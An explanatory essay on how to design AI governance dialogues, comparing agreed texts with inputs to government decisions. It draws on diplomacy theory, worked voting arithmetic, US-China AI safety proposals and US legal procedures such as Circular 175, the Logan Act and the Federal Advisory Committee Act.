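# Agreed texts or inputs to government decisions: how to design AI governance dialogues

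## What a dialogue can produce, and who takes part

An AI governance dialogue is a meeting or series of meetings at which parties with different interests discuss how to develop, test, use or regulate artificial intelligence. The parties may be governments, AI companies, universities, research institutes or campaign groups, and they need not negotiate anything. Both a summit of heads of government and a two-day workshop for thirty people count as dialogues.

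The organizer of a dialogue has to decide what it should produce. In an agreed-text design, the organizer wants the meeting to end with a document whose content the participants accept as their own. In an input design, the organizer plans to give decision-makers options, findings or an overview of views, without asking participants to agree on a text.

Suppose a research institute invites thirty people to a workshop on how governments should test new AI models before companies release them. Eight are officials from four governments, ten work for AI companies and twelve are academics. If the institute chooses the agreed-text design, it circulates a draft statement a month ahead, and the group spends most of the second day on the wording. An official may need clearance from her government to accept a sentence she likes, and a company engineer may have no authority, under his contract or the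 law, to accept any sentence. If the institute chooses the input design, the group spends the second day comparing three ways of testing, and the institute sends a paper on their costs to the ministries that must pick one. The official and the engineer can talk in detail because nobody will ask them to sign a statement. The ministries learn a good deal about testing, but they don't learn whether these thirty people, or their employers, would support a particular choice.

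### Tracks and capacities

Diplomats classify meetings by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between governments, Track 1.5 talks mix officials, usually attending unofficially, with outside experts, and Track 2 talks are between people who do not represent governments. These definitions follow *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy*, in which staff of the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) explain their practice. Usage varies. Track Two diplomacy "defies easy definition", according to Peter Jones's *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* (2015), and USIP's *Peacemaker's Toolkit*, a handbook for mediators, applies "Track II" to any activity that supports official talks, directly or indirectly. A dialogue can also change track. The talks behind the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization began as Track 2 and ended as Track 1.

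The invented workshop is Track 1.5, provided its eight officials attend in a personal capacity, meaning their words commit no employer or government. Someone who attends in an official capacity represents a government or organization, and others may attribute their words to it. According to USIP, officials attending in a personal capacity can go beyond their government's talking points and try out a policy idea on foreign counterparts before it enters the official process. Experts in Track 2 talks usually know their government's position, but nobody expects them to defend it.

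People who speak in a personal capacity still have outside ties, and designers of such bodies take this into account. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that created an international scientific panel on AI, provides for 40 members who serve in their personal capacity. It also requires candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal interests, and allows no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation.

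In *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organizers from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) expect participants from Chinese institutions to have closer government connections, on average, than their American counterparts. This may limit what the Chinese participants can say and change how others interpret them. The guide is based on published work about earlier dialogues and its authors' judgment, since little research on AI dialogues existed at the time. It also advises organizers to make sure that participants understand the limits of each other's influence, which is useful advice for any mixed meeting. Without that understanding, trust suffers when a company does something that its own employee argued against during the dialogue.

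### The Chatham House Rule

Many organizers reinforce participation in a personal capacity with the Chatham House Rule, which the London institute Chatham House devised in 1927. Under its current wording, participants "are free to use the information received" but may not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speaker or of any other participant. IoD's *What does the Chatham House Rule actually mean* corrects the common misconception that participants may not repeat anything outside the meeting. An official at the testing workshop may tell her minister that one company spends only two weeks testing a model before release, so long as she does not identify the company or the speaker. The Rule therefore suits an input design well, because officials can pass on what they hear without naming the source.

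The Chatham House Rule protects less than many participants assume. It does not protect the content of a meeting. An organizer who wants that protection needs to hold the meeting "off the record", which Chatham House (2024), in its code of conduct for members, defines as meaning that nobody may use the information for publication. The current Rule also does not hide the fact that a meeting took place. ICDS's *The Chatham House Rule* records that an older version barred participants from revealing that they had received the information at that meeting. Colleagues and rivals in the room also still hear who said what.

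In AI dialogues, the main worry can be the information that participants disclose. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, describe two kinds of leak from unofficial US–China talks: know-how for building systems with offensive or dual-use abilities, and information about how capable a country's systems already are. A participant may disclose either one deliberately, to build trust, or accidentally, while explaining where a company is investing. Removing the speaker's name does not undo either leak, so Guest and Williams recommend choosing safer topics, such as lessons from national regulation or from putting risk assessments into practice.

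Enforcement is weak too. Chatham House can exclude members and guests who break the Rule at its own events, but it accepts no responsibility for breaches at anyone else's. When an organizer cannot penalize breaches, the Rule works only if participants regard it as "morally binding", a phrase that ICDS reproduces. Under its code, the Rule is also not designed to conflict with competition law, which matters when rival companies take part.

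Guest and colleagues favour confidentiality for unofficial dialogues but warn that it reduces accountability and may do more harm than good in meetings between governments. They are undecided about secret guest lists. A secret list lowers the political risk of attending, but it denies participants credit for coming and can make the event look less credible. They suggest publishing some of the names as a compromise.

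### Forms of output

Seven forms of output run, roughly, from the one that asks least of participants to the one that asks most.

| Form | Who writes it | Who must approve it | Whom it commits | Whom it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing public | Nobody, or each participant privately | Nobody | Nobody | The people whom participants brief |
| Rapporteur's note | A note-taker whom the organizer appoints | The organizer, at most | Nobody | Participants, often the public as well |
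| Chair's summary | The chair or co-chairs, with their staff | The chair or co-chairs | Nobody but the chair, who answers for the account | Participants, the next meeting, the public |
| Options paper | The organizer's staff or a small drafting group | Its authors; participants may check how it describes their views | Nobody to any option | Officials with a decision to make |
| Statement signed by individuals | The organizer or some of the signers | Each signer | The signers, as individuals | Governments, companies, the public |
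| Declaration negotiated by governments | Government delegations, often from the host's draft | Every government that joins | Those governments, politically | Other governments, companies, the public |
| Binding agreement | Government negotiators | Each state, under its own procedure for consent | Those states, in law | The states that join and their authorities |

A meeting that publishes nothing can still have effects if its ideas or results make their way into official decisions or negotiations, a process practitioners call transfer. The channels USIP lists include confidential briefings, memos, speeches and newspaper articles. Some organizers also issue a readout, a short public account of the meeting. In talks between two sides, each side often publishes its own. American and Chinese developers might each skip a safety measure because they believe the other side will not reciprocate.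 Guest and colleagues think a readout could weaken that belief by putting on public record that experts in both countries are worried.

A rapporteur's note gives more detail but still binds nobody. In April 2026 Wilton Park, a British venue for policy dialogues, brought together technology companies, regulators, officials, civil society groups and young people for three days. *Childhood in the age of Artificial Intelligence* (Wilton Park, 2026), the resulting report, lists dozens of suggested actions, including a new national institute to set standards for AI and children, and "binding and urgent regulation on AI". According to a closing notice, such reports are the rapporteur's personal interpretation and do not represent the policy of Wilton Park or the British government. The notice allows the report to include a demand for binding regulation even though technology companies attended the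 meeting. It also means that a minister cannot tell from the list whether one participant wanted such regulation or nearly all of them did.

Naming the speakers can make up for part of that loss. The US National Academies, which advise on science and medicine, instruct reviewers of their workshop proceedings to check that the text attributes every view to one or more individual participants, and to flag any sentence that a reader could mistake for consensus. A minister who reads such proceedings knows who holds each opinion, but the speakers give up the anonymity that the Chatham House Rule would have given them.

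In a chair's summary, the chair decides how much weight to give each view. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) covers a meeting of about 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society. It uses phrases such as "participants agreed", "many participants" and "it was suggested" without naming the participants concerned. The government states in the summary that it included some points because they were Britain's own priorities, beyond its role as chair. It separated the two roles more clearly in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), its summaries of the first day's roundtables, which it published as chair and expressly not as government policy. Because participants don't have to approve the text, a chair's summary can be used for meetings of almost any size. In the *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement*,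 two co-chairs, Al Mesmar and Bouverot (2025), summed up a Geneva event that drew more than ten thousand people. Any agreement reported in such a summary is the chair's own reading. For example, the co-chairs of the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance "observed four areas of emerging convergence" (United Nations, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*).

An options paper sets out several possible courses of action with their advantages and disadvantages, and does not choose one. The Bletchley summary contains something close to a first draft of one. It lists eight points for later summits to take up, including a rule that developers must prove a model safe before they deploy it. Officials would need a much fuller comparison, however, because only the entry on open-source models weighs a benefit against a risk. According to the National Academies, the reasoning behind a recommendation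 may cover the pros and cons of the alternatives, including doing nothing, and then the reasons for preferring one. An options paper covers all of this except the reasons for preferring one. Because it makes no recommendation, an official can help with it without taking a position, although participants may still argue over which options to include.

Signing is a different act, because each signer vouches for the whole text. Scientists have signed documents on AI such as the Beijing statement of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and Guest and Williams note that some people from companies signed it too. People who sign in a personal capacity commit only themselves, though readers may well draw conclusions about their employers. Experts can also agree on a text as members of a committee, as they do for the consensus study reports of the National Academies. The members draw joint conclusions,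 and all of them must approve the final version before anyone outside sees it.

Governments that negotiate a declaration make a political commitment that no court will enforce. At Bletchley, the attending countries agreed on the Bletchley Declaration, about the risks of the most advanced AI and the need to cooperate on them. The companies that attended were not parties to it. Their undertakings on testing went into a separate statement of session outcomes, shared by countries and companies. The summit also produced a chair's summary, which covered everything on which nobody had sought agreement. States commit to the most in a binding agreement, because those that join accept legal duties. The UK government's Bletchley summary mentions one example, the treaty on AI and human rights that the Council of Europe was then negotiating.

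### One text as input to another

The two designs combine easily, because an agreed text can serve as an input to a later decision, as happened in United Nations talks on security in cyberspace. In 2015 a small group of government experts agreed on a report with eleven voluntary norms for the conduct of states. All member states then agreed by consensus to be guided by it, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Open-ended Working Group* (2021). In 2019 a working group open to every state held an informal meeting with companies, academics and civil society groups. David Koh, the head of Singapore's cyber security agency, chaired the meeting, and the states received his summary as an input to their negotiation.

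That negotiation ended in March 2021 with a hybrid text. According to *The OEWG Final Report* (2021), an analysis by the former diplomat Paul Meyer for the Geneva foundation ICT4Peace, the states reached agreement only by dividing the text into a consensus section and a chair's summary. The summary preserved proposals that lacked universal support so that their sponsors could raise them again. The UN has planned a similar sequence for AI. Governments are to agree on "common understandings" as an input to a 2027 review of its Global Digital Compact, a framework for cooperation on digital technology. An organizer can thus choose a separate design for each stage of a process.

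Whether an agreed text or an input to government decisions works better depends on whether anybody uses the result, whether it has content, and who can take part, and only evidence can settle these questions. USIP staff hold that unofficial dialogues do best when they have some connection to the formal policy process, but visible results are a poor measure of a dialogue's use because a private briefing leaves fewer traces than a declaration. Every state accepted the consensus section of the 2021 cyber report, but Meyer found that its core section on norms largely reaffirmed pledges made six years earlier and repeated one norm word for word. Many companies and civil society groups failed to get accreditation to the talks that produced the report, and the final session excluded all non-governmental participants. An unofficial workshop can invite all of these groups. Whether officials and company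 staff will also come, and what they will feel free to say, may depend on whether the invitation mentions a text to sign.

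## Theory: what agreement adds to a dialogue and what it costs

Asking people to sign something makes a dialogue harder to join, so an organizer should know what the signatures will add. Most of the theory on this question comes from research on treaties and peace talks, so the organizer of a two-day AI workshop has to judge how much of it applies.

### What an agreed text adds

An agreed text can create common knowledge, which means that everybody in a group knows a fact, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. This matters when rival developers skip a safety measure because each expects the other to skip it. Suppose an AI company gains 1 unit if it and its rival both test new models for longer, and loses 3 if it does so alone. Longer testing is then worthwhile only if the company thinks its rival is more than 75 per cent likely to do the same. Private worry on both sides does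 not produce that confidence, but a public statement signed by people from both companies might, because each company knows that the other has seen it. The effect is weaker when the signers commit only themselves, not their employers.

A text also gives later talks a reference point. *The demand for international regimes* (Keohane, 1982) describes an international regime as the principles, norms, rules and procedures "around which actor expectations converge". If the testing workshop agrees that someone other than the developer should test a model, the next meeting can start by discussing who that should be.

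Outsiders can hold the signers to the text. Victor (2016), in *What the Framework Convention on Climate Change Teaches Us About Cooperation*, draws on research into European agreements on acid rain and North Sea pollution. Governments were wary of binding commitments they might not honour, but offered "stretch" goals when commitments were non-binding. In the North Sea case, regular high-level conferences and reviews of what each government had done turned such goals into plans that governments followed. A one-off workshop has no such reviews, so mainly dialogues that meet again gain this benefit.

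Finally, a text needs a deadline, which forces choices that people would otherwise put off. But delegates may also meet the deadline by postponing the hardest question. Victor credits the French hosts of the 2015 Paris climate conference with focusing delegates on the harm that failure would do. The talks on finance could easily have collapsed, but delegates settled on a sum that required little beyond what was already happening and left the accounting rules for later.

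### The least enthusiastic party

The best-known argument against requiring agreement comes from Arild Underdal, a Norwegian political scientist who studied fisheries management in the North-East Atlantic. According to his "law of the least ambitious program" (1980), when all significant parties must agree and they judge a measure only on its merits, "collective action will be limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". Suppose 29 people at the testing workshop would accept a call for eight weeks of testing before release, but one company engineer would accept no more than two. If everyone must agree, the statement calls for two weeks or leaves the subject out.

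*The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, by Hovi and Sprinz, sets out the law's three assumptions: decisions require unanimity, parties choose according to the consequences they expect, and each party cares only about its own gains. Underdal accepted that arguments, side-payments and political pressure can sometimes move a reluctant party. In 1998 he added that only "pivotal" parties, those an agreement cannot do without, have a veto in practice. The engineer is pivotal if his company is one of the few that develop the most capable models, but the others can go ahead without him if it is one of hundreds that only use those models.

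Unanimity can also protect an ambitious text once one exists. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, any permanent member of the UN Security Council could have vetoed sanctions, but once the Council had imposed them, any permanent member could veto their removal. Hovi and Sprinz conclude that unanimity favours existing decisions, provided that they stay in force when talks fail. A first agreement on AI testing in a permanent intergovernmental body could gain this protection even if it required little. A workshop statement could not, because participants in the next workshop can start from a different draft.

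The order in which a chair puts proposals to the group can also affect which one it adopts. Suppose half the participants want a strong clause and half a weak one, and all of them prefer either clause to none. If the chair starts with the strong version, its opponents can reject it, knowing that everyone will then accept the weak one. If the chair starts with the weak version, the group ends up with the strong one for the same reason. Hovi and Sprinz derive this result for two states, assuming that nobody can credibly threaten to walk out and that a rejected version stays rejected. The second condition is hard to ensure in an informal meeting.

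Replacing unanimity with a voting rule may not solve the problem Underdal describes, because many international bodies that have voting rules use them less than their founding documents suggest. Hovi and Sprinz reproduce data on international environmental agreements showing that the formal rule was unanimity or consensus in 47 per cent of cases, but the parties actually decided that way in 79 per cent. Qualified majority voting was the formal rule in 22 per cent of cases and was used in 8 per cent. An organizer who announces a 90 per cent threshold should therefore expect participants to keep looking for wording that wins over the last few.

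Another response is to narrow the subject. Hung (2025) argues in *Breaking Down AI Safety* that consensus is easier to reach in specialized panels and conferences, each with a balanced mix of participants, which can then feed their results into the broad summits. Victor favours small groups of countries, which have fewer possible objectors. But governments outside a small group have less reason to treat its text as a reference point.

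### How many clauses survive

Requiring unanimity can remove most of a text even when each participant objects to very little. Suppose the draft at the testing workshop has 20 clauses, and each of the 30 participants accepts any given clause with probability 0.95, independently of the others. Each participant then objects to one clause on average. All 30 accept a given clause with probability 0.95^30, or about 0.21, so about 4 of the 20 clauses remain under unanimity. If the organizer instead keeps every clause that at least 27 people accept, each clause has a 0.94 probability of staying in, and about 19 remain. With ten participants instead of 30, unanimity would leave about 12 clauses.

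Real objections are seldom independent. Officials from one government may have the same instructions, and some clauses are more contentious than others. The table shows how the result changes under other assumptions.

| Assumption about the 30 participants | Clauses kept by unanimity | Clauses kept at a 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each accepts any clause with probability 0.95, independently | 4 | 19 |
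| Three blocs of ten each decide as one, and each bloc accepts a clause with probability 0.95 | 17 | 17 |
| Each accepts 15 easy clauses with probability 0.99 and 5 contested ones with probability 0.83, independently | 11 | 16 |
| Redrafting raises acceptance of every clause to 0.99, independently | 15 | 20 |

When people object in blocs, unanimity removes far fewer clauses, and the threshold has no advantage because a single bloc of ten can defeat a clause under either rule. In the case with contested clauses, the average rate of acceptance is still 0.95, but the organizer loses the clauses that mattered most. Unanimity almost certainly removes all five of them, and the threshold saves about one. Redrafting helps a good deal, but acceptance would have to reach about 0.998 for unanimity to keep 19 clauses.

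A threshold works only if the objectors are dispensable. If the three people who reject a clause on testing work for the three companies with the most capable models, the support of the other 27 is worth little. The organizer can record the dissent by keeping the clause and printing the objection and the reasons for it alongside. A minister then learns how much support the clause has and who might resist it.

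Participants can also sign a text clause by clause. Under the first assumption in the table, each participant has a 0.36 probability of accepting all 20 clauses, so only about 11 of the 30 could sign the complete draft. With separate signing, each clause would get 28 or 29 signatures on average. But both recorded dissent and separate signing expose the people who hold back. An official may find it harder to explain at home why her name is missing from one clause than why she signed nothing.

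### Vague wording and bargaining

Redrafting often wins acceptance by removing content. All 30 participants might accept the sentence "Developers should test models appropriately before release", but the official takes it to mean tests by an outside body, and the engineer takes it to mean what his company already does. This clause would count as a success in the calculation, yet a minister who relied on it would wrongly assume that the participants agreed on what testing is required.

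Victor, who served on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the international body that assesses climate research, thinks that approval by consensus "favors oblique language and a high ratio of bold pronouncements to practical realities". He considered the goals of keeping warming below 2 or 1.5 degrees unachievable, and complained that the panel's summary for policymakers did not say so bluntly. He thought nobody in the official process had an incentive to say it, because no single country was accountable for a collective goal. His example suggests that, besides the timid texts Underdal's law would lead us to expect, consensus can produce texts that are too bold when no party has to deliver what they promise.

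Vague wording is sometimes useful because it can keep people talking who would otherwise leave. But the organizer should at least find out how much disagreement it hides, for example by asking each participant, before anyone signs, to name a current practice that the clause would rule out. If the answers differ widely, it would be more honest to record the dissent or include two versions of the clause than to keep the single sentence.

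Drafting can also displace analysis. Herbert Kelman, a social psychologist at Harvard, spent decades running problem-solving workshops, mainly for Israelis and Palestinians. In each workshop, politically influential members of two hostile communities meet in private, with social scientists guiding the discussion. The participants examine each side's needs, fears and political constraints before looking for solutions both could accept. In *Interactive Problem Solving*, Kelman (1998) calls this "direct, noncommittal communication" and firmly distinguishes it from negotiation. Peter Jones also recommends such workshops in his book on Track 2 diplomacy. He wants participants to analyse the dispute together instead of repeating their positions, because this can produce options that bargaining over fixed shares would not.

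Bargaining gives people a reason to withhold the information a group needs for joint analysis. Suppose the engineer knows that his company could double its testing time at little cost. If the group is negotiating a minimum testing period, he has a reason to keep quiet, because admitting this would weaken his position. The same fact would help a group that was trying to work out which tests find the most problems per week.

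A dialogue can move from analysis to writing a text. Between 1994 and 1999 Kelman and Nadim Rouhana, a fellow organizer, led a working group of influential Israelis and Palestinians that set out to write joint papers for publication. The papers framed the hardest issues and explored ways of resolving them, but the group did not intend them as draft agreements. An AI dialogue could likewise start with analysis and turn to a text later, if the participants then saw a use for one. The analysis may not succeed, though. Rouhana, in *Interactive Conflict Resolution*, found only anecdotal evidence that workshops of this kind teach participants what their organizers hope. The method also comes from violent conflicts between communities, whose members bring different fears to a meeting than AI engineers do.

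### Advocating a policy or widening the choice

Roger Pielke, an American scholar of science policy, distinguishes two ways experts can engage with policy, and the distinction can clarify what kind of help a dialogue offers. In his *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, an "issue advocate" wants to reduce the available choices, often to a single preferred one. An "honest broker of policy alternatives" makes "an effort to expand (or at least clarify) the scope of choice" (quoted in The New Atlantis' *Devaluing Science*) and lets the decision-maker narrow the options.

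A statement that calls for mandatory outside testing is advocacy in this sense, and a paper that compares three ways of testing is brokerage. Pielke regards advocacy as fundamental to a healthy democracy, so his distinction is not an argument against signing statements. An organizer who believes that one policy is clearly right, and that governments are ignoring it, has good reason to collect signatures. When officials already accept that they must act but are unsure how, a comparison of options is more useful to them.

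The distinction does not match the two designs exactly. Thirty people can agree on a list of options, or on findings that favour no policy, and an options paper can covertly promote one policy. Pielke calls it "stealth" advocacy when scientists promote a policy while presenting themselves as concerned only with the science. If the testing paper left out the option of no new rules, or of halting releases, its authors would have narrowed the minister's choice without telling her. Letting any participant add an option, even one that nobody else supports, partly guards against this. Brokerage also takes a range of expertise that one scientist rarely has, so a mixed workshop is well placed to do it. According to 4S's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, an essay from a scholarly society for the study of science, honest brokers are more often organizations than individuals.

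### How ideas reach governments

An input design depends on transfer, which Rouhana breaks into three steps: participants must learn something at the meeting, retain it when they return home, and use it in what they say and do. He saw participants in his own long-running workshops "unlearn" insights between meetings, as they went back to hearing only one side's explanation of events. Those who remembered might keep quiet for fear that colleagues would accuse them of siding with the enemy, or might qualify the new idea until it had little force. If each step worked for half the people who reached it, about four of the 30 participants would use what they had learned, and decision-makers would still have to listen to them.

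Rouhana warns that organizers easily overestimate their influence, and measured evidence of transfer is scarce. His analysis still offers a reason to write something down. A participant can reread a paper after the meeting, which helps her remember its content, and she can cite it to colleagues, which is safer than presenting a rival's argument as her own. A signed statement and an options paper both serve these purposes, but with a statement she can also point to the other names on it.

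The conditions that help participants change their minds may make it harder for them to change policy. Kelman and Cohen (1976), in *The Problem-Solving Workshop*, listed this possible conflict among the method's central issues. An academic with no government ties can revise her views freely but may have nobody to brief, while a minister's adviser can brief the minister the next morning but has to be careful about what he concedes because he has that access.

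Researchers on Asian security forums call the same problem, at the level of whole organizations, the autonomy dilemma. Closeness to government brings influence but narrows what people can say. The main example is the Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific (CSCAP), an unofficial network that prepares studies for the ASEAN Regional Forum, where governments discuss security. *Evaluating Track II Approaches to Security Diplomacy in the Asia Pacific* (Simon, 2001) tests CSCAP against the theory of "epistemic communities", networks of experts who influence governments through their knowledge, and finds some support for it in innovation, early warning and consensus-building. Rüland, reviewing such dialogues across the region, counts their "great proximity to government" among their flaws. China joined CSCAP on condition that its members would never discuss Taiwan, although the founders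 had hoped that an unofficial forum could handle the subject.

Agreed texts make the dilemma worse because participants with government ties can block them. In 1997 some members of ASEAN-ISIS, a network of Southeast Asian policy institutes close to their governments, drafted a statement criticizing Hun Sen's coup in Cambodia. Other members objected that it would interfere in a country's internal affairs, and the network never issued it, although the draft reached some foreign ministers privately. An organizer can reduce the problem by publishing an options paper under the institute's own name, so that no participant can veto it.

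Influence also brings a risk of misuse. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) presents exchanges between scientists as a way to make AI safety less political, and says their value depends on how the findings reach policymakers. It also warns that policymakers can co-opt, reframe or blame supposedly independent experts. An options paper is more exposed to this than a short agreed text, because an official can quote the advantages of the option she already preferred and omit its drawbacks.

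### Two positions on AI dialogues

In an October 2023 guide, Guest and colleagues advise organizers of unofficial dialogues that include American and Chinese experts to promote "collaborative truth-seeking" over negotiation. They argue that participants will then be more likely to reach true beliefs about the risks and will find it easier to work together afterwards. The guide recommends technical sessions, because technical questions more often have clear right answers. It cites the Pugwash conferences of Cold War scientists as a case in which a cooperative ethos helped somewhat, though national loyalties persisted.

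Guest and colleagues expect most of a dialogue's influence to come from participants talking privately to their own institutions. They ask organizers only to consider a public readout, which could name policies the participants support and questions on which they remain unsure. They still hope participants will converge on safety measures, and for deadlocked discussions they suggest small working groups, which may find a shared position. Their main political worry is backlash, since officials may see an unofficial group as conducting foreign policy without permission. A joint text with policy demands could plausibly make that impression worse. To address this worry, they advise facilitators to make clear that participants represent only themselves.

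The American and Chinese governments agreed to set up an official dialogue on AI after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Sheehan (2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel" as the dialogue's aim. Each country would reduce risks because its own security requires it, whatever the other does. The two would share some methods for detecting and limiting dangerous abilities, and each would learn what the other is doing. Binding agreements would be "a bonus rather than the immediate goal". Sheehan also opposes using the dialogue for bargaining, such as trading Chinese safety measures for looser American controls on chip exports, because he doubts that a country would do safety work properly if it did so only as a concession.

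Both positions treat understanding as more important than an agreed text, but they differ on trust. Guest and colleagues want participants to build high-trust relationships. Sheehan calls trust between the two governments unrealistic and unnecessary, and instead wants each side to gain confidence in the other's understanding of the technology and its risks. An official's claim to take a risk "very seriously" proves little, but hours of detailed questions tend to show whether the official's government has thought about it. The two positions are compatible because individual scientists can trust each other even when their governments do not.

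By Sheehan's argument, each government may learn more about the other's intentions from detailed talks than from a jointly signed sentence. But only the people in the room and those they brief learn it, so common knowledge that includes companies, legislators and other countries would still require something public. Sheehan concedes that parallel action may prove insufficient, depending on how the technology develops. Parallel action would fail, for example, if a safety measure were so burdensome that neither country would adopt it alone. The two governments would then need a text that commits them both.

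## Law and rules: what participants may say and sign

Governments and companies usually let their people say more at a meeting than they let them sign. The rules behind this difference affect who can join each kind of dialogue and how long the organizer must wait for an answer.

### Instructions, approval and signature

A diplomat in an official negotiation follows instructions that set out the positions her capital has approved. When another delegation proposes something outside them, she can oppose it, ask for new instructions or accept it ad referendum, meaning provisionally, subject to approval at home. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a signature ad referendum becomes a full signature once the state confirms it. Delegations also use ad referendum acceptance informally for non-binding texts, and a chair may circulate a final version and treat silence by a set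 deadline as consent. A workshop organizer can copy either method. The risk is that agreement on the text breaks down afterwards, since a change requested by one capital obliges everyone else to review the wording again.

Approval takes time because several offices have to clear a text. A sentence about testing AI models before release may concern the trade and defence ministries as well as the foreign ministry, and each may want different wording. If participants redraft the text on the last afternoon, an official may have to start the approval process again.

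Attending a meeting doesn't commit a government to anything, although it suggests the government thinks the subject matters. A government endorses a declaration by letting the host list it as a supporter, usually without anyone physically signing. Signing a treaty is a formal legal act that may bind the state immediately or only after ratification. Organizers should say in the invitation which of these acts, if any, they will ask governments to take.

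### The American procedure for agreements

American officials who negotiate binding agreements follow the Circular 175 procedure, named after a 1955 State Department circular and set out in *Negotiation and Conclusion* (2006), a chapter of the department's manual. The Secretary of State or an authorized officer must approve in writing before anyone negotiates a significant agreement or holds exploratory discussions about one with a foreign government. The office proposing the talks sends a memorandum, which the department's lawyers and any agency with a substantial interest must clear. Approval to negotiate does not include approval of the text or permission to sign, although the office can request authority to negotiate and sign in one memorandum. During the talks, negotiators may not present anything beyond their instructions as the American position, and they must clear substantive changes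 to the draft.

The State Department tries to answer most requests from other agencies within 30 days, according to its rule in the Federal Register (2023). The Department of Commerce's *Treaties and Other International Agreements* (1992) requires staff to send an agreement's text to the department's lawyers at least 60 days before signing. A two-day meeting fits such a schedule only if delegates come to confirm a text their governments have already settled.

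The Commerce order exempts discussions that are not negotiations, and it describes negotiations as "structured discussions intended to lead to an international agreement", so the purpose of a meeting matters. A government scientist needs no authority under this order to compare testing methods with foreign colleagues, but she would need it if her agency sent her to draft a binding agreement with their agency on sharing test results.

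Whether a text is binding depends on its substance rather than its title. Under the Federal Register rule, the parties must be states, state agencies or intergovernmental organizations, they must intend to bind themselves under international law, and the undertaking must be significant and specific. A "memorandum of understanding" between two national AI institutes could therefore be an international agreement, while a statement signed by academics and engineers could not, whatever it promised. Under the rule, vague language, such as a promise to "help develop a more viable world economic system", is often a sign that the parties did not intend to be bound. Government lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer vague wording even when it isn't needed to win over the last objector. Drafters can keep clauses more precise by stating that the text is not legally binding.

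### Reporting non-binding texts to Congress

Before September 2023, an American agency could keep a text out of the regular reports to Congress by making it non-binding. Congress has since amended the Case-Zablocki Act to cover some of these texts. The amended law (U.S. Code, *United States international agreements and non-binding instruments; transparency provisions*) requires the Secretary of State to send Congress each month the text of every "qualifying non-binding instrument" and explain the legal authority for it. The other participant may be a foreign government, an international organization or a non-state body such as a foreign company. An instrument qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on American foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either congressional foreign affairs committee writes to the Secretary about it.

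The factors in the Federal Register rule include whether a text addresses a significant new policy, affects state laws or interests the public. A first American–Chinese text on testing AI models would probably meet the standard. However, the department will usually not report texts from the regular work of the United Nations, the G20 and similar groupings, or general outcomes of meetings between senior officials, if they become public within 30 days. A promptly published declaration from a large AI summit might therefore go unreported, while a text that two governments kept private would be more likely to be reported. The Act does not cover instruments made under the authorities of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies.

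These duties are lighter than those under Circular 175. An agency has 15 days after finalizing an instrument to send it to the State Department. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and application*, in force in July 2026, a breach of the procedure does not affect the instrument's status. But an official who expects Congress to read a text has good reason to seek clearance first. The rules do not mention options papers or chair's summaries, and probably do not cover them, because no agency accepts such a document as its own undertaking.

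### Private diplomacy and the Logan Act

The Logan Act of 1799 makes it a crime for private American citizens to communicate with a foreign government, without authority from the United States, in order to influence that government's conduct in a dispute with the United States or to defeat American measures. Congress passed it after George Logan, a Pennsylvania doctor, sailed to France on an unofficial mission during a naval conflict between the two countries.

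The Justice Department's *The Logan Act* (2020), a legal opinion, concludes that the law is constitutional and still enforceable. But no court has ever convicted anyone under it, and the last indictment the department knew of was more than 150 years old. The department supported repealing the law in the late 1970s. The Congressional Research Service's *Conducting Foreign Relations Without Authority* quotes a commentator who called it a "paper dragon or sleeping giant".

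The requirement of intent protects most participants in AI dialogues. An American academic who explains to Chinese officials how to test models for dangerous abilities is not trying to influence a dispute. If she urged them to retaliate against American controls on chip exports, she would come much closer to committing the offence, and a signed text would be evidence of it. Prosecution would still be unlikely, but critics can invoke the Act against a dialogue they dislike, which adds to the risk of political backlash that Guest and colleagues describe. An organizer can lower that risk by telling the State Department about the dialogue beforehand and keeping live disputes between the governments out of any joint text.

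### When an American agency asks outsiders for advice

The law most clearly favours gathering input over producing an agreed text when a US federal agency convenes outsiders. Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, a group is an advisory committee if an agency establishes or uses it to obtain the group's advice or recommendations. The current rules, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), exclude from the Act meetings that seek "individual rather than consensus advice", such as workshops and roundtable discussions. They also exclude groups that meet to exchange facts or information with officials.

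Earlier official guidance, which FindLaw reproduces, made the same distinction. It applied the Act only to groups that advise "as a group", and allowed officials to meet many people together to hear their individual views. The distinction survived a rewrite of the rules in December 2025. The General Services Administration's *Aligning the Federal Management Regulation (FMR) With the Administration's Deregulatory Priorities* (2025) explains that the government removed material that no statute required.

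Suppose an agency holds the testing workshop itself and invites the ten company employees and twelve academics. If it asks each of them for their own view on how long developers should test a new model, it can meet them as soon as they are free. If it asks all 22 to agree on a period and recommend it, it has probably created an advisory committee. The agency must then consult the General Services Administration and explain in writing why the committee is essential, what it will cost and why no other source could supply the advice. It must also recruit members with a fair balance of views and publish a notice, normally at least seven days before it files a charter. The committee cannot meet until the agency has filed the charter with the relevant committees of Congress, among others. A designated federal officer attends the meetings, and the committee normally ends after two years unless the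 agency renews it.

These requirements let the public see who is advising the government and at what cost. That is worth some trouble for a body that will give advice for years, but the requirements are excessive for a two-day workshop. An official who wants to hear from outsiders this month has a strong incentive to ask for individual views.

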